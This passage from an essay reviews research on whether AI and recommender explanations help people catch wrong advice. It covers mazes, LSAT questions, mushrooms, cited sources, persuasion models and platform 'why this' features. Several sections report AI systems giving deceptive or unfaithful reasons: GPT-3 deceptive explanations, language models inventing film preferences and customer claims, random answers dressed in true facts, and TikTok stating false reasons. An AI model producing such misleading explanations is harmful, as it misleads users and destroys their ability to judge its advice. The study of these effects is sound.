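| LSAT | Advice and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

(The 57.0% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.)

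On the shape puzzles, people recovered from wrong advice in 30 of 80 decisions when they saw probabilities and in 13 of 80 when they saw a fluent written reason. These are small samples, and the revised version of the paper found no statistically significant differences in recovery between the kinds of support (p = 0.055). The groups also received advice from different systems. The written reasons came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, and the probabilities came with answers from a neural network trained on such puzzles. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in the mistakes people saw.

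The LSAT result is stronger and in the opposite direction. People who saw the model's reasons followed more right advice and recovered from more wrong advice than any other group. Their accuracy was significantly higher than every other group's, and they were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. They still failed to recover from more than half of the model's wrong answers.

The effort of checking may explain the contrast. A reader can compare a written reason directly with the argument in an LSAT question, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture, much as participants had to trace written moves through a maze. Effort can't be the whole explanation, because the experts' reasons were also in words and helped much less. Fok and Weld had classified the written reasons from an earlier experiment on logic questions as unverifiable. Either these newer reasons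 were easier to verify or that classification was too strict.

Showing the model's probabilities did not help people on the LSAT questions because the model often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers. A stated probability is useful only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong.

### People can check only what they already understand

The maze experiments suggest that explanations help most with hard decisions. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI system suggested a profession and, for about half the participants, highlighted the words that counted most for and against its suggestion.

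The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no advice. With easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw only the suggestion. This advantage shrank as biographies became harder, and for the hardest ones the highlights may have increased overreliance. Even with easy biographies, people chose the system's wrong answer more often than they did without advice.

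The evidence is modest. The effect of highlights changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but this result comes from 14 biographies. When Zhang and colleagues compared each group with unaided decisions at a given level of difficulty, the increases in wrong answers did not differ significantly between people with and without highlights.

The two studies can both be right because their tasks are difficult in different ways. A large maze takes work, but anyone who checks can see that a path through a wall is wrong. A hard biography is short and fits two professions. Highlighting "patients" doesn't help a reader choose between physician and surgeon, because both have patients.

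Choosing a film is usually more like reading the biographies. An accurate description may not help someone tell whether they will find a slow family drama moving or dull, though the word "musical" is enough for someone who can't stand musicals to reject a suggestion.

### Mushrooms that look alike

One of the better results for explanations comes from mushroom picking, where a mistake can be fatal because many edible mushrooms have poisonous lookalikes. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) had 328 visitors to an Austrian art festival look for mushrooms in an artificial indoor forest. An app on a tablet suggested what each mushroom was, and visitors decided whether it was edible and whether to pick it.

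In *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team reports that all visitors saw a ranking of likely species with percentages. One version of the app gave no further explanation, while the other added similar photographs of known mushrooms and a coloured map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the suggestion. Visitors who saw these explanations judged edibility more accurately and made better decisions about what to pick. They did not report significantly more trust in the app, so greater trust does not seem to explain the improvement.

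The festival experiment replicated the main result of *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, an online study with 410 people. The online study also taught some participants how the AI system worked in general. That knowledge does not show whether a particular mushroom is a death cap, and it did not significantly improve their decisions.

A third experiment, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, tested the types of explanation separately with 501 people. The similar photographs helped most. A person can compare the mushroom with the photographs and notice that the stem doesn't match. A coloured map shows only which parts of the image influenced the system, and many festival visitors had found the map hard to understand. The photographs seemed particularly useful when they looked reassuring next to a right suggestion or worrying next to a wrong one.

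The experiments show that an explanation can help people catch mistakes. But the researchers chose the mushrooms by hand to include both reassuring and worrying explanations, so a real app might produce worrying explanations for its wrong suggestions much less often.

Experts can benefit too. In *Explainable AI improves task performance* (Senoner and Schallmoser, 2024), factory workers inspected electronic products and radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Both groups did better when the AI system explained its suggestions. The factory workers made 9,600 assessments, and explanations cut their median error rate to a fifth of what it was with unexplained suggestions. Like the mushroom hunters, the factory workers could compare each suggestion with something in front of them, and they had the training to recognise a defect.

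### Making people decide first

People may skip checking advice because accepting it is easier. Cognitive forcing can make accepting it harder, for example by having people answer before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such designs reduced overreliance significantly more than showing explanations alone.

Vasconcelos and colleagues note that with these designs people also followed correct advice less often, and that they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits were greatest for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so those who most need a push to check may gain least.

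More recent results are mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several versions in AI-assisted writing and found that most differences in overreliance between them were not statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer each shape puzzle three times, first alone, then after seeing advice, and finally after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the advice and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed with the advice but rose with the explanation.

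So answering first did not make the explanations useful in that task, but it did give people an opinion to defend. When their first answer differed from the system's, the least confident people switched to the system's answer 82% of the time, and the most confident switched 36% of the time. Confidence protects people from the system's mistakes only if they have good reasons for it.

### Sources and visible contradictions

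Links to sources make an answer easier to check without adding an argument for it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with a written explanation, some with three links, and some with both.

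| What people saw | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Discrimination | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 51.5% |

Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers chose questions whose wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made them follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often, which is what a good explanation should do. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of this reduction in overreliance.

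Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. On questions where Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click and 19.5% when there were no links. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the difference isn't necessarily due to reading the sources. Answers took about two minutes with a click and one minute without, and many people apparently didn't think clicking was worth the extra minute.

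Links can also reduce people's doubt even if they don't open them. People were more confident when an answer had sources, even when it was wrong, and several wrote that the links made Theta seem more credible. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but irrelevant or invented links might increase confidence just as much.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves, which readers could notice without looking anything up. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its figures were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanations were contradictory, compared with 83.3% when they were consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed from the others in other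 ways.

### Warnings and stated uncertainty

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes methods that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves from methods that help them judge how reliable the system is. Warnings and uncertainty markings belong to the second group. They are meant to correct people's estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong, without changing how much effort checking takes.

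In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people answered LSAT questions with help from a language model. A permanent disclaimer was the only method that significantly improved their reliance on the model, reducing both overreliance and underreliance. Highlighting uncertain parts of the answer made people trust their own judgement more when the model was wrong, but they also tended to use the model less when it was right. None of the methods clearly improved reliance on a second task.

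The disclaimer's success is surprising because the same message appears with every answer, so it cannot show which answers are wrong. If it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, it must have done so by making them read more carefully. That effect might fade on a site people visit every day, as they stop noticing the message.

Uncertainty information has helped more in other studies, though not on Cohen and colleagues' LSAT questions. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which uncertainty information improved people's decisions compared with a prediction alone, and a 2021 experiment in which explanations did not.

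### Fewer reasons, and reasons against

A long list of reasons takes time to read and may hide the one that matters. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, had people predict a person's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. A simple AI model gave a prediction, and GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each fact, such as education or type of charge, might support it. Showing people all the analyses, together or one at a time, did not significantly improve their accuracy.

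The researchers then used data on earlier participants' reactions to model how each analysis changes people's decisions. A program used this model to choose which analyses to show. People saw fewer analyses, made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong predictions than with the other ways of presenting the analyses. Their decisions improved even though GPT-4 had written every analysis to support the prediction. Some of the supporting points may have been weak enough to make people suspicious.

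The program worked because it selected analyses to help people decide correctly. The same method could select the analyses most likely to produce a sale, and the format would look the same to the shopper.

Another option is to include a reason against the suggestion. Polleti, de Souza and Cozman (2020), in *Why should I not follow you?*, generated such reasons by looking for advantages of a competing item that the recommended one lacks. If a rival phone has a long-lasting battery and the recommended phone doesn't, the battery is a reason against the recommendation. In a simulation with a university course recommender, their method found at least one reason against 85.1% of the suggestions.

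Polleti and colleagues showed 31 students phone recommendations, first with one reason in favor of each phone and then with one reason for and one against. Most students said the second version increased their trust and made them more confident of choosing well. The researchers also report that it was more persuasive. But everyone saw the two versions in the same order, which may have affected the results, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone chose a better phone. Greater confidence may also lead students to check the recommendations less.

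A reason against the recommended item could still be useful because it brings in an alternative. It gives a shopper who cares about battery life something specific to compare, which is closer to what Fok and Weld think people need to judge whether an option is the best one.

### What shoppers and viewers can check

A shopper can look up a camera's zoom in the specifications and compare it with other cameras in a minute or two. If the explanation claims an 11x zoom and the camera has 5x, the shopper will probably catch the error. Sample photographs taken at full zoom could show a beginner what the number means, much as similar photographs helped the mushroom hunters.

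A viewer can check a film's cast, genre and running time but not whether they will enjoy it, and a film can match its description exactly and still bore them. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 30% chance of disliking a film and would pay $20 to avoid a wasted evening. If reviews would reveal 40% of bad matches, reading them is worth 0.3 × 0.4 × $20 = $2.40. A more detailed explanation may make the facts quicker to check, but if those facts don't help much in predicting enjoyment, checking them will still reveal few bad matches.

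A trailer may be a better check because it gives the viewer a small sample of the film, although the studio picks the scenes. Music listeners can sample the song itself. Listening for twenty seconds takes less effort than reading a paragraph about the song, so a listener with a skip button hardly needs an explanation.

Explanations are most likely to help users catch mistakes about facts they care about and know how to interpret, such as a tent that is too small or a lens that doesn't fit the camera. A good recommender system makes few of these mistakes, since it can check the same facts itself. The remaining mistakes will tend to be about taste, which are the hardest for users to check, and a long run of good suggestions gives users less reason to try.

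## Explanations that mislead

A viewer who can't check whether a film will suit them has to rely on what the platform chooses to mention, so an explanation can mislead them even if everything it says is true.

### Three faults

Suppose a shop recommends a tent to a family of four. The table shows three ways the explanation could mislead them.

| Fault | What the family reads | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
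| False claim | "Sleeps four" | The tent sleeps two |
| One-sided selection | "Light, and goes up in five minutes" | Both points are true, but many reviewers complained about leaks |
| Unfaithful reason | "We picked this because it sleeps four" | It does sleep four, but the shop ranked it first because it earns more on it |

The family can catch the false claim by looking at the specifications. They would catch the one-sided selection only if they read the reviews or suspected that something was missing. They could not detect the unfaithful reason from any information about the tent. That reason may not harm this purchase, since the family does need room for four, but it misleads them about how the shop ranks tents, and they may trust its next suggestion too much.

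One explanation can have all three faults, even if nobody intended them. A language model prompted to write something appealing about a tent may fail to mention that it leaks, or make up a feature, without anyone at the shop noticing.

### True but one-sided points

*Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (Balog, Radlinski and Petrov, 2023) tested one-sided selection directly. The researchers asked 129 people which of 400 films they had seen and liked, then combined three recommender algorithms to rank the films each person had not seen. In each of 12 rounds, participants imagined they were travelling alone and could rent one of three films for free. The choices included one film each from the top, middle and bottom thirds of their ranking.

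Participants always saw each film's title, poster and synopsis. In ten of the rounds, they also saw four short points from reviews of each film, such as "action-packed" or "quite corny and unrealistic". A balanced explanation had two favourable points and two unfavourable ones. In eight rounds, the researchers picked one of the three films at random and made three or all four of its points either favourable or unfavourable. The other two films kept balanced explanations.

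| Film | Chosen with no explanations | Chosen with balanced explanations | Chosen when its own points were mostly favourable | Chosen when its own points were mostly unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | 43% | 40% | 49% | 37% |
| Middle match | 31% | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Worst match | 26% | 32% | 38% | 21% |

Favourable points raised how often people chose the worst match from 32% to 38%, and unfavourable points lowered how often they chose the best match from 40% to 37%. These are changes of 6 and 3 percentage points, which Balog and colleagues report as relative changes of almost 19% and 9%. The 95% intervals extend 7 to 9 points either side of each of the four rates, so they overlap in both comparisons, and neither change is convincing on its own.

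The results are more convincing when the three rows are averaged. People chose the tilted film about 43% of the time when its points were favourable and 29% of the time when they were unfavourable. If the points had made no difference, they would have chosen it a third of the time. Each average is based on about 500 choices, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for the decrease is borderline.

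Whether the tilt helps people depends on which film it favours. Favourable points about the best match raised the share of participants who picked it to 49%, so a platform that praised films according to how well they fit would steer more people towards good choices. But "best" and "worst" are the algorithms' predictions, and participants who saw no explanations picked the predicted best film only 43% of the time. Nobody watched the films, so some people who picked the "worst" match may have chosen well.

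Even with balanced explanations, people favored the best match less strongly than they did without explanations. Without explanations, they chose the best match 17 percentage points more often than the worst. With balanced explanations, the difference was 8 points and the intervals overlapped. Balog and colleagues suggest that this may be noise, or that seeing both sides encourages people to take a chance on a less obvious film.

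Giving every film equal praise and criticism may also hide real differences between films. Each film got two compliments and two complaints, however many of its reviewers had enjoyed it, so a film that nearly everyone loved looked much like one that most people disliked. A platform that always gives one reason for and one reason against each recommendation could mislead people in the same way.

The format seems to matter too. Half of the explanations were lists with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons. For the other half, a language model turned the same kinds of points into sentences, for example that some people found the film suspenseful but others thought it a bad remake. With lists, people chose a film with mostly unfavourable points about 24% of the time, well below a third. With sentences, they chose it about 34% of the time, so the complaints apparently didn't put people off. Favourable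 points attracted people in both formats (45% with lists and 41% with sentences).

These averages are calculated from the published shares, and each covers only about 250 choices, so they are at most a hint that fluent prose softens criticism. This possibility is worth testing properly because platforms increasingly use language models to write their explanations.

### Summaries that change a reviewer's verdict

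Shops also use language models to summarise reviews, and a summary can misrepresent a review by leaving things out or inventing them. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, report that summaries changed the overall sentiment of the original text in 26% of cases, averaged over the models tested. The texts included product reviews and media interviews.

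Researchers asked 70 people to read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. The difference is about 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms, though the paper and the university both describe it as people being 32% more likely to buy.

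That is a very large effect, but the researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that only 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries of Amazon reviews, depending on the model, turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6% to 7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% of those by the fourth.

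If 2% of summaries raise willingness to buy by 32 points, the average increase across all summaries is about 0.6 points. The more common change, from positive to neutral, probably lowers willingness to buy. So the experiment shows that a summary can badly mislead people when it reverses a review, but it gives no reason to think that AI summaries raise sales by anything like 32 points overall.

A summary that changes a review's sentiment doesn't always distort it. In one example, a reviewer praised a tablet's apps and wallpaper at length, complained about its storage and battery, and finally returned it. A second language model classified the review as neutral and the first model's summary as negative. A shopper might well find the negative summary more accurate, since the reviewer sent the tablet back.

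Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly says that the AI hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products. That figure comes from a separate test, in which models had to decide whether news items from after their training were true, and it doesn't measure how often product summaries contain invented facts.

### False claims that sound like reasons

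*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people judged either news headlines or trivia statements. Each person rated 20 statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise the rating. The feedback was wrong about half the time. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

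People believed false headlines more, and true headlines less, when a wrong verdict came with reasons than when it came alone. Deceptive reasons were also more persuasive than honest ones, even though the two did not differ significantly in word count, sentiment or reading level. If the same happened with recommendations, reasons would make people worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones. That would be a more serious problem than the one seen in several of the experiments on AI advice, where explanations made people more likely to follow right and wrong advice by the same amount.

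Part of the result may have a less worrying explanation. People who already lean towards the truth can't move much further when an honest system agrees with them, while a deceptive system has more room to change their minds. The researchers also kept only GPT-3's best reasons, to test deception at its most effective.

One of the paper's examples raises a further doubt because it is mislabelled. It treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. If the experiment used the same labels, anyone persuaded by that "deceptive" explanation was right to change their mind. One mislabelled trivia item would not affect the results for headlines, but it shows how hard it is to build such a test.

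Neither a high score on a test of reflective thinking nor lower trust in AI reliably protected people from misleading explanations. Participants did find a reason less credible when the verdict did not follow from it, as when someone argues that a tent must be waterproof because it won a design award. Noticing such flaws protects shoppers from bad arguments, but not from a logical argument built on a made-up fact. A shopper who is falsely told that the tent has a sealed double roof, for example, would sensibly expect it to stay dry.

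Newer work shows how easily a recommender system could produce made-up facts. In the 2026 study by Wardatzky and colleagues, the researchers told a language model to make the system more transparent to someone who occasionally watches films. The model wrote the invented film explanations that people rated highest. A larger and a smaller model made up preferences in the same way.

Asking for transparent explanations raised people's ratings of transparency, but none of the resulting explanations that participants saw contained any information about how the system had chosen the film. A company that used such ratings to check whether its explanations were transparent could wrongly conclude that they were.

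A platform could not rely on other language models to catch invented facts. Fourteen models rated the explanations, and on average they gave the version with invented facts 3.55 out of 5 and the version based only on the real link 2.61. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend checking the facts separately. This should be fairly easy for a platform, which can compare the text with the user's viewing history.

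### True facts attached to random answers

An unfaithful explanation can convince people even when the system does no reasoning at all. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024), 162 people each made eight predictions about whether a person was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day at a place in Australia, or whether water was safe to drink. They had help from a supposed machine learning system called SAL3, which actually picked its answers at random. The researchers chose cases so that SAL3 was right half the time.

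About half the participants also saw an explanation. A program looked up similar cases in real data and reported, for example, that 86% of people with similar values had a low risk of stroke. If fewer than 60% of the similar cases supported SAL3's answer, the program left out the percentage and wrote that the answer would have changed if certain values, such as the wind speed, had been different. The facts in the explanations were real, but they had not affected SAL3's answer.

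People who disagreed with SAL3 at first were more likely to switch to its answer if they saw an explanation. The odds of switching were 2.18 times as high, but the 95% interval is wide (1.04 to 4.56) and only just excludes no effect. Among people with no confidence in their first answer, about 87% switched with an explanation and 71% without. Among confident people, the figures were 14% and 10%.

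Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers and more likely to say they trusted the system. Agreement with SAL3 increased their confidence even more, although SAL3's answers were random and so were no evidence that people were right.

People who switch more often to answers that are right half the time don't necessarily become less accurate on average. The harm is that they trusted the system more because of reasoning it had never done. Someone misled in the same way by a film recommender might keep following its suggestions long after they should have stopped.

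An unfaithful reason can still carry information about the correct answer. SAL3 was right in four of the six cases where it gave a percentage, but in only two of the six where it didn't. Someone who followed SAL3 only when it gave a percentage would have been right in eight of the twelve cases, even though the system was guessing. The percentages came from real data, but participants didn't know why some explanations lacked one, so they had little chance of using this pattern.

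### Persuasion for a goal many people share

Some explanations try to persuade people for reasons other than the seller's benefit. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, published in July 2026, tested explanations that a language model wrote to steer people towards greener products. The 529 participants chose between four instant coffees or four hotels, all of which matched their stated preferences. The greener options were two coffees with recyclable or similar packaging and two hotels with an environmental certificate.

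| Explanation of the greener items | Share choosing a greener item |
|---|---|
| Only how the item fits the person's preferences | 51% |
| Also names the packaging or certificate | 54% |
| Also describes the benefit, such as less landfill waste | 69% |
| Also mentions that other customers chose it for this reason | 67% |

Only naming the advantage made no significant difference, but both of the more persuasive versions did. The increase from 54% to 69% came from the wording, since people in both groups learned of the same packaging or certificate and saw the same green badge. However, persuasive wording can also inform, since a traveller who has never heard of the Green Key certificate for hotels learns more from a sentence explaining it than from its name.

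Participants gave up very little by making the greener choice. All four items matched the features they cared about most, prices were hidden, and nobody had to buy anything. The persuasive versions made the decision feel easier, and people were equally satisfied with their choices in all four groups. That is reassuring if the greener coffee is just as good. But a seller could use the same wording to promote the coffee with the highest profit margin, and the results suggest that customers might find the choice just as easy and be just as satisfied with it.

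The researchers used another language model to check the explanations for false claims, and two researchers checked a sample by hand. The model classified 99.2% of the environmental claims as supported by the item's packaging or certificate. The rest were slight exaggerations, such as a promise that "recyclable" packaging would be recycled.

This check did not cover the claims about other customers. One coffee explanation stated that people browsing similar blends had "widely chosen" the product for its recyclable packaging. The model was told to include a concrete observation of what similar customers had done, but the published prompt contained only the user's preferences and the item's attributes, so the model seems to have made these claims up. If so, the increase to 67% is partly evidence of the effect false claims can have, even though the study took more care over accuracy than most.

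A shop could fix this by using its real sales figures and leaving the sentence out when few customers had chosen the greener item. The explanation would then be true but one-sided, because customers would hear about other people's choices only when those choices supported the shop's goal.

### How much a platform can gain from persuasion

These experiments show that misleading reasons can work, but not how far a platform could go before users stopped listening. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published a model for calculating that limit for a user who can't be fooled. Their example was a prosecutor trying to convince a judge, but the same numbers apply to a recommender system.

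Suppose 30% of a platform's suggestions suit the user. The user gains 1 from accepting an item that suits them and loses 1 from accepting one that doesn't, so they accept an item if it has at least a 50% chance of suiting them. The platform knows which items suit the user, but wants the user to accept as many as possible. It decides in advance which items to praise, and the user knows this policy.

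If the platform praises every good item and a share q of the bad ones, the chance that a praised item suits the user is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × q)

This is 50% when q is 3/7, so the platform can praise three of every seven bad items and the user will still accept everything it praises.

| Platform's policy | Items accepted | Accepted items that are wrong | User's average gain per suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
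| Gives no reasons | 0% | none | 0 |
| Praises only good items | 30% | none | +0.30 |
| Praises good items and 3/7 of bad ones | 60% | half | 0 |
| Praises everything | 0% | none | 0 |

Under the third policy, the user accepts 60% of the platform's suggestions, twice as many as if the platform were honest. Half of the accepted suggestions are wrong, so the user's gains and losses cancel out, leaving them no better off than if the platform had given no reasons. The user knows that praise is right only half the time, but accepting a praised suggestion isn't a mistake, because it is as good as their alternative.

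The platform can't go any further. It has to be honest about some of the bad items to persuade this user at all. If it praised everything, praise would carry no information, so the chance that an item was right would be back at 30% and the user would reject every suggestion.

Discrimination is misleading here. The user accepts all of the good items and 43% of the bad ones, so their discrimination is 57 percentage points, compared with zero without reasons. An experiment that measured only discrimination would make the platform's reasons look very successful. The reasons do carry information, but the platform has chosen just enough to change the user's decisions without making the user any better off. To find out whether an explanation benefits users, a researcher also needs to know how many suggestions are bad and how much harm a bad one does.

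The outcome changes if most suggestions are good. If 70% of items suit the user, a user who is given no reasons will accept everything and gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per suggestion on average. Honest reasons would raise this to 0.7 by warning the user off the bad items, but the platform would lose 30% of its acceptances. A platform that cares only about acceptance would therefore prefer to give no useful reasons. This situation is likely with a good recommender system, and it would explain why platforms so rarely tell people that they may not like a film.

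A platform usually has more at stake than whether people accept its recommendations. Suppose it earns $1 from each sale but loses $2 whenever a customer returns an item they dislike. Praising a bad item then loses it more money than it makes, so honesty is the most profitable policy. Free returns and easy cancellation can therefore make explanations more honest. They matter less for a song, because the listener loses only three minutes and may never connect the disappointment with the platform.

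Real users may also be easier to persuade than the user in the model. Someone who takes all praise at face value will accept every suggestion if the platform praises everything. In the original example, they will be wrong 70% of the time and lose 0.4 per suggestion on average, so they would be better off if the platform gave no reasons. The experiments by Danry, Sadeghi and their colleagues suggest that many people behave more like this user, at least when they have no reason to be suspicious.

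### What a user can learn from what is missing

One theory is more optimistic about one-sided explanations. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom analysed a seller who can hide facts but can't lie about them. A buyer who knows that the seller wants a sale should assume that anything left out is bad news, which forces the seller to reveal nearly everything.

Suppose that cameras have battery lives of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 hours, all equally common, and that a shop may state a camera's battery life or leave it out. The reasoning goes as follows:

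1. If no shop stated the battery life, buyers would assume the average, 6 hours. A shop selling an 8- or 10-hour camera would do better to state it.
2. Buyers would then know that an unstated battery life is 2, 4 or 6 hours, or 4 on average. A shop selling a 6-hour camera would now state it too.
3. An unstated battery life would then be 2 or 4 hours, or 3 on average, so a shop selling a 4-hour camera would state it as well.
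4. Only the 2-hour cameras would be left, and buyers would know exactly what silence meant.

By this reasoning, one-sided explanations should do no harm, because users discount them. A family told that a tent is light and quick to put up would notice that nobody mentioned rain. In SAL3, for example, the program left out the percentage whenever it was unimpressive. A participant who knew this could have treated a missing percentage as a reason for doubt, and would usually have been right.

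The argument depends on several conditions that often don't hold on a shopping or streaming site. The first is that the user knows the motive. Danry and colleagues told participants only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive, and Sadeghi and colleagues presented SAL3 as a tool to help label data. Both studies therefore show how people react to misleading reasons they have no cause to suspect. Shoppers know that a shop wants to sell them something and may be more sceptical, but they may see an AI assistant's paragraph as neutral advice.

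The user must also know that the platform has the missing fact. Suppose the shop has no battery data for half of its cameras. A missing battery life may then mean only that the shop doesn't know it, and buyers who reason correctly will assume about 5.1 hours. The shop can now safely leave out the battery life of its 2- and 4-hour cameras, so someone who buys a 2-hour camera will have expected more than twice as much. Limited space has a similar effect. If an explanation has room for only three facts, the buyer can't tell whether the shop left out the battery life because it was bad or because it was the fourth most important point.

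Omissions are also harder to interpret when tastes differ. Everyone prefers a longer battery life, so everyone can draw the same conclusion when an explanation doesn't mention it. But some viewers love slow films and others don't. A platform that doesn't mention a film's pace may be hiding a drawback from one viewer and a selling point from another, so neither can learn much from the omission.

The theory's most important assumption is that sellers can't lie. If a language model can write "10-hour battery" about any camera, buyers learn no more from a stated battery life than from a missing one, and the theory's reasoning fails. Shops do face legal and commercial penalties for false specifications, and buyers can check a battery, but nobody is likely to check or punish a claim that a film is perfect for someone who loves clever dialogue.

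Finally, an explanation may leave out a fact about the platform. Spotify, for example, promotes some songs for a commission. A listener who knows this could infer which songs are promoted if all the unpromoted ones were labeled as such. Without those labels, the listener can identify promoted songs only if Spotify discloses the promotion or an outside audit uncovers it.

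## What social media and shopping platforms tell their users

Users of social media and shopping platforms, like Spotify's listeners, depend on what the company chooses to tell them about its recommendations. Most large platforms now offer some explanation, but users often have to look for it.

### The explanations on offer

TikTok users can see why a video was recommended by opening the share panel and tapping a question mark labelled "Why this video". According to TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022), the reasons cover the user's activity (videos watched, liked or shared, comments and searches), accounts they follow or might want to follow, and whether the video is recent or popular in their region. Facebook had launched a similar screen, "Why am I seeing this post?", three years earlier. *More Clarity, More Control* (2019) describes it as the first time the company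 built information about ranking into the app.

Netflix labels some rows of titles "Because you watched", followed by the name of a film or series. It uses a member's viewing history and ratings, along with data from members with similar tastes, to estimate how likely they are to enjoy a title, but the label mentions only one of these inputs. A Quartz reporter who had just watched the superhero series *The Defenders* got some obvious suggestions, but also *White Gold*, a comedy about window salesmen. Such a link may come from what other members watched, so the label can be true without telling the viewer what the two series have in common.

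Instagram's Your Algorithm feature shows people an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations, and lets them ask for more or less of each topic or add new ones. Posts recommended because of a topic carry a label such as "From Running". The feature started with short videos in December 2025 and reached the whole app in June 2026, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025).

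Each format lets users catch some mistakes and miss others.

| Explanation | What a user could catch | What a user could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok: "You commented on similar videos" | A false claim about their own activity | How much their comments counted |
| Netflix: "Because you watched" a title | A suggestion based on a film they hated, or that someone else in the household watched | The influence of other members' viewing |
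| Instagram: "From Running" | An interest they have lost or never had | Why the system chose this running post over another |
| Amazon's Help Me Decide: why one product suits the shopper | A feature that doesn't fit, such as a tent that is too small | A better product that the text doesn't mention |

Only the last of these gives much information about the item itself. The others mainly help users notice that the system's profile of them is wrong, which is useful when that caused the bad recommendation. Someone who gave up running after an injury, for example, can remove the topic. But the label doesn't help users tell a dull running video from a good one, because both get the same label.

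Users also usually have to look for the explanation. *Behind the Feed* (Guo and Wei, 2026) records 210 places in the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn where the platform tells users something about how it recommends posts, targets ads or enforces its rules. Of the 114 that concerned recommendations, only 9% appeared alongside the post, 58% were in a menu, and the rest were in settings or help pages.

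About 8 of the 114 recommendation messages linked to something like an activity history that the user could check, and about 2 let the user contest the recommendation. Links to evidence were more common for ads (25%) than for recommendations (7%). These figures count the messages an app contains, regardless of how often people see them. Guo and Wei did not check whether the messages were true.

### Audits of TikTok and Facebook

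Researchers outside the company can't easily check whether an explanation is true, because they can't see what produced the recommendation. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) created automated TikTok accounts so that they would know everything the accounts had done and could compare it with the reasons TikTok gave.

Many of the reasons TikTok gave for its recommendations did not match what the accounts had done. One account had never posted a comment, but TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. A person who never comments would notice the error at once, but someone who comments occasionally probably wouldn't, because they can't remember every comment and almost any two videos are similar in some way.

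The audit can't show where the false reasons came from. TikTok may generate explanations with a program that has little connection to the ranking system, or it may have attributed similar users' behaviour to this account. Either way, a user who tried to change their recommendations by commenting less would be relying on a false explanation of how the system works.

Mousavi and colleagues also found that some generic reasons, such as the video being popular in the user's country, appeared in every explanation. Because these reasons come with good and bad suggestions alike, they can't help anyone tell the two apart.

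TikTok may have fixed these problems since. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that their results were hard to reproduce and soon out of date. *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, from KInIT, the Slovak research institute involved in that work, recommends continuous auditing with automated accounts that behave more like real people. The 34% figure is therefore good evidence that a large platform gave its users false reasons, but not that TikTok still does so at that rate.

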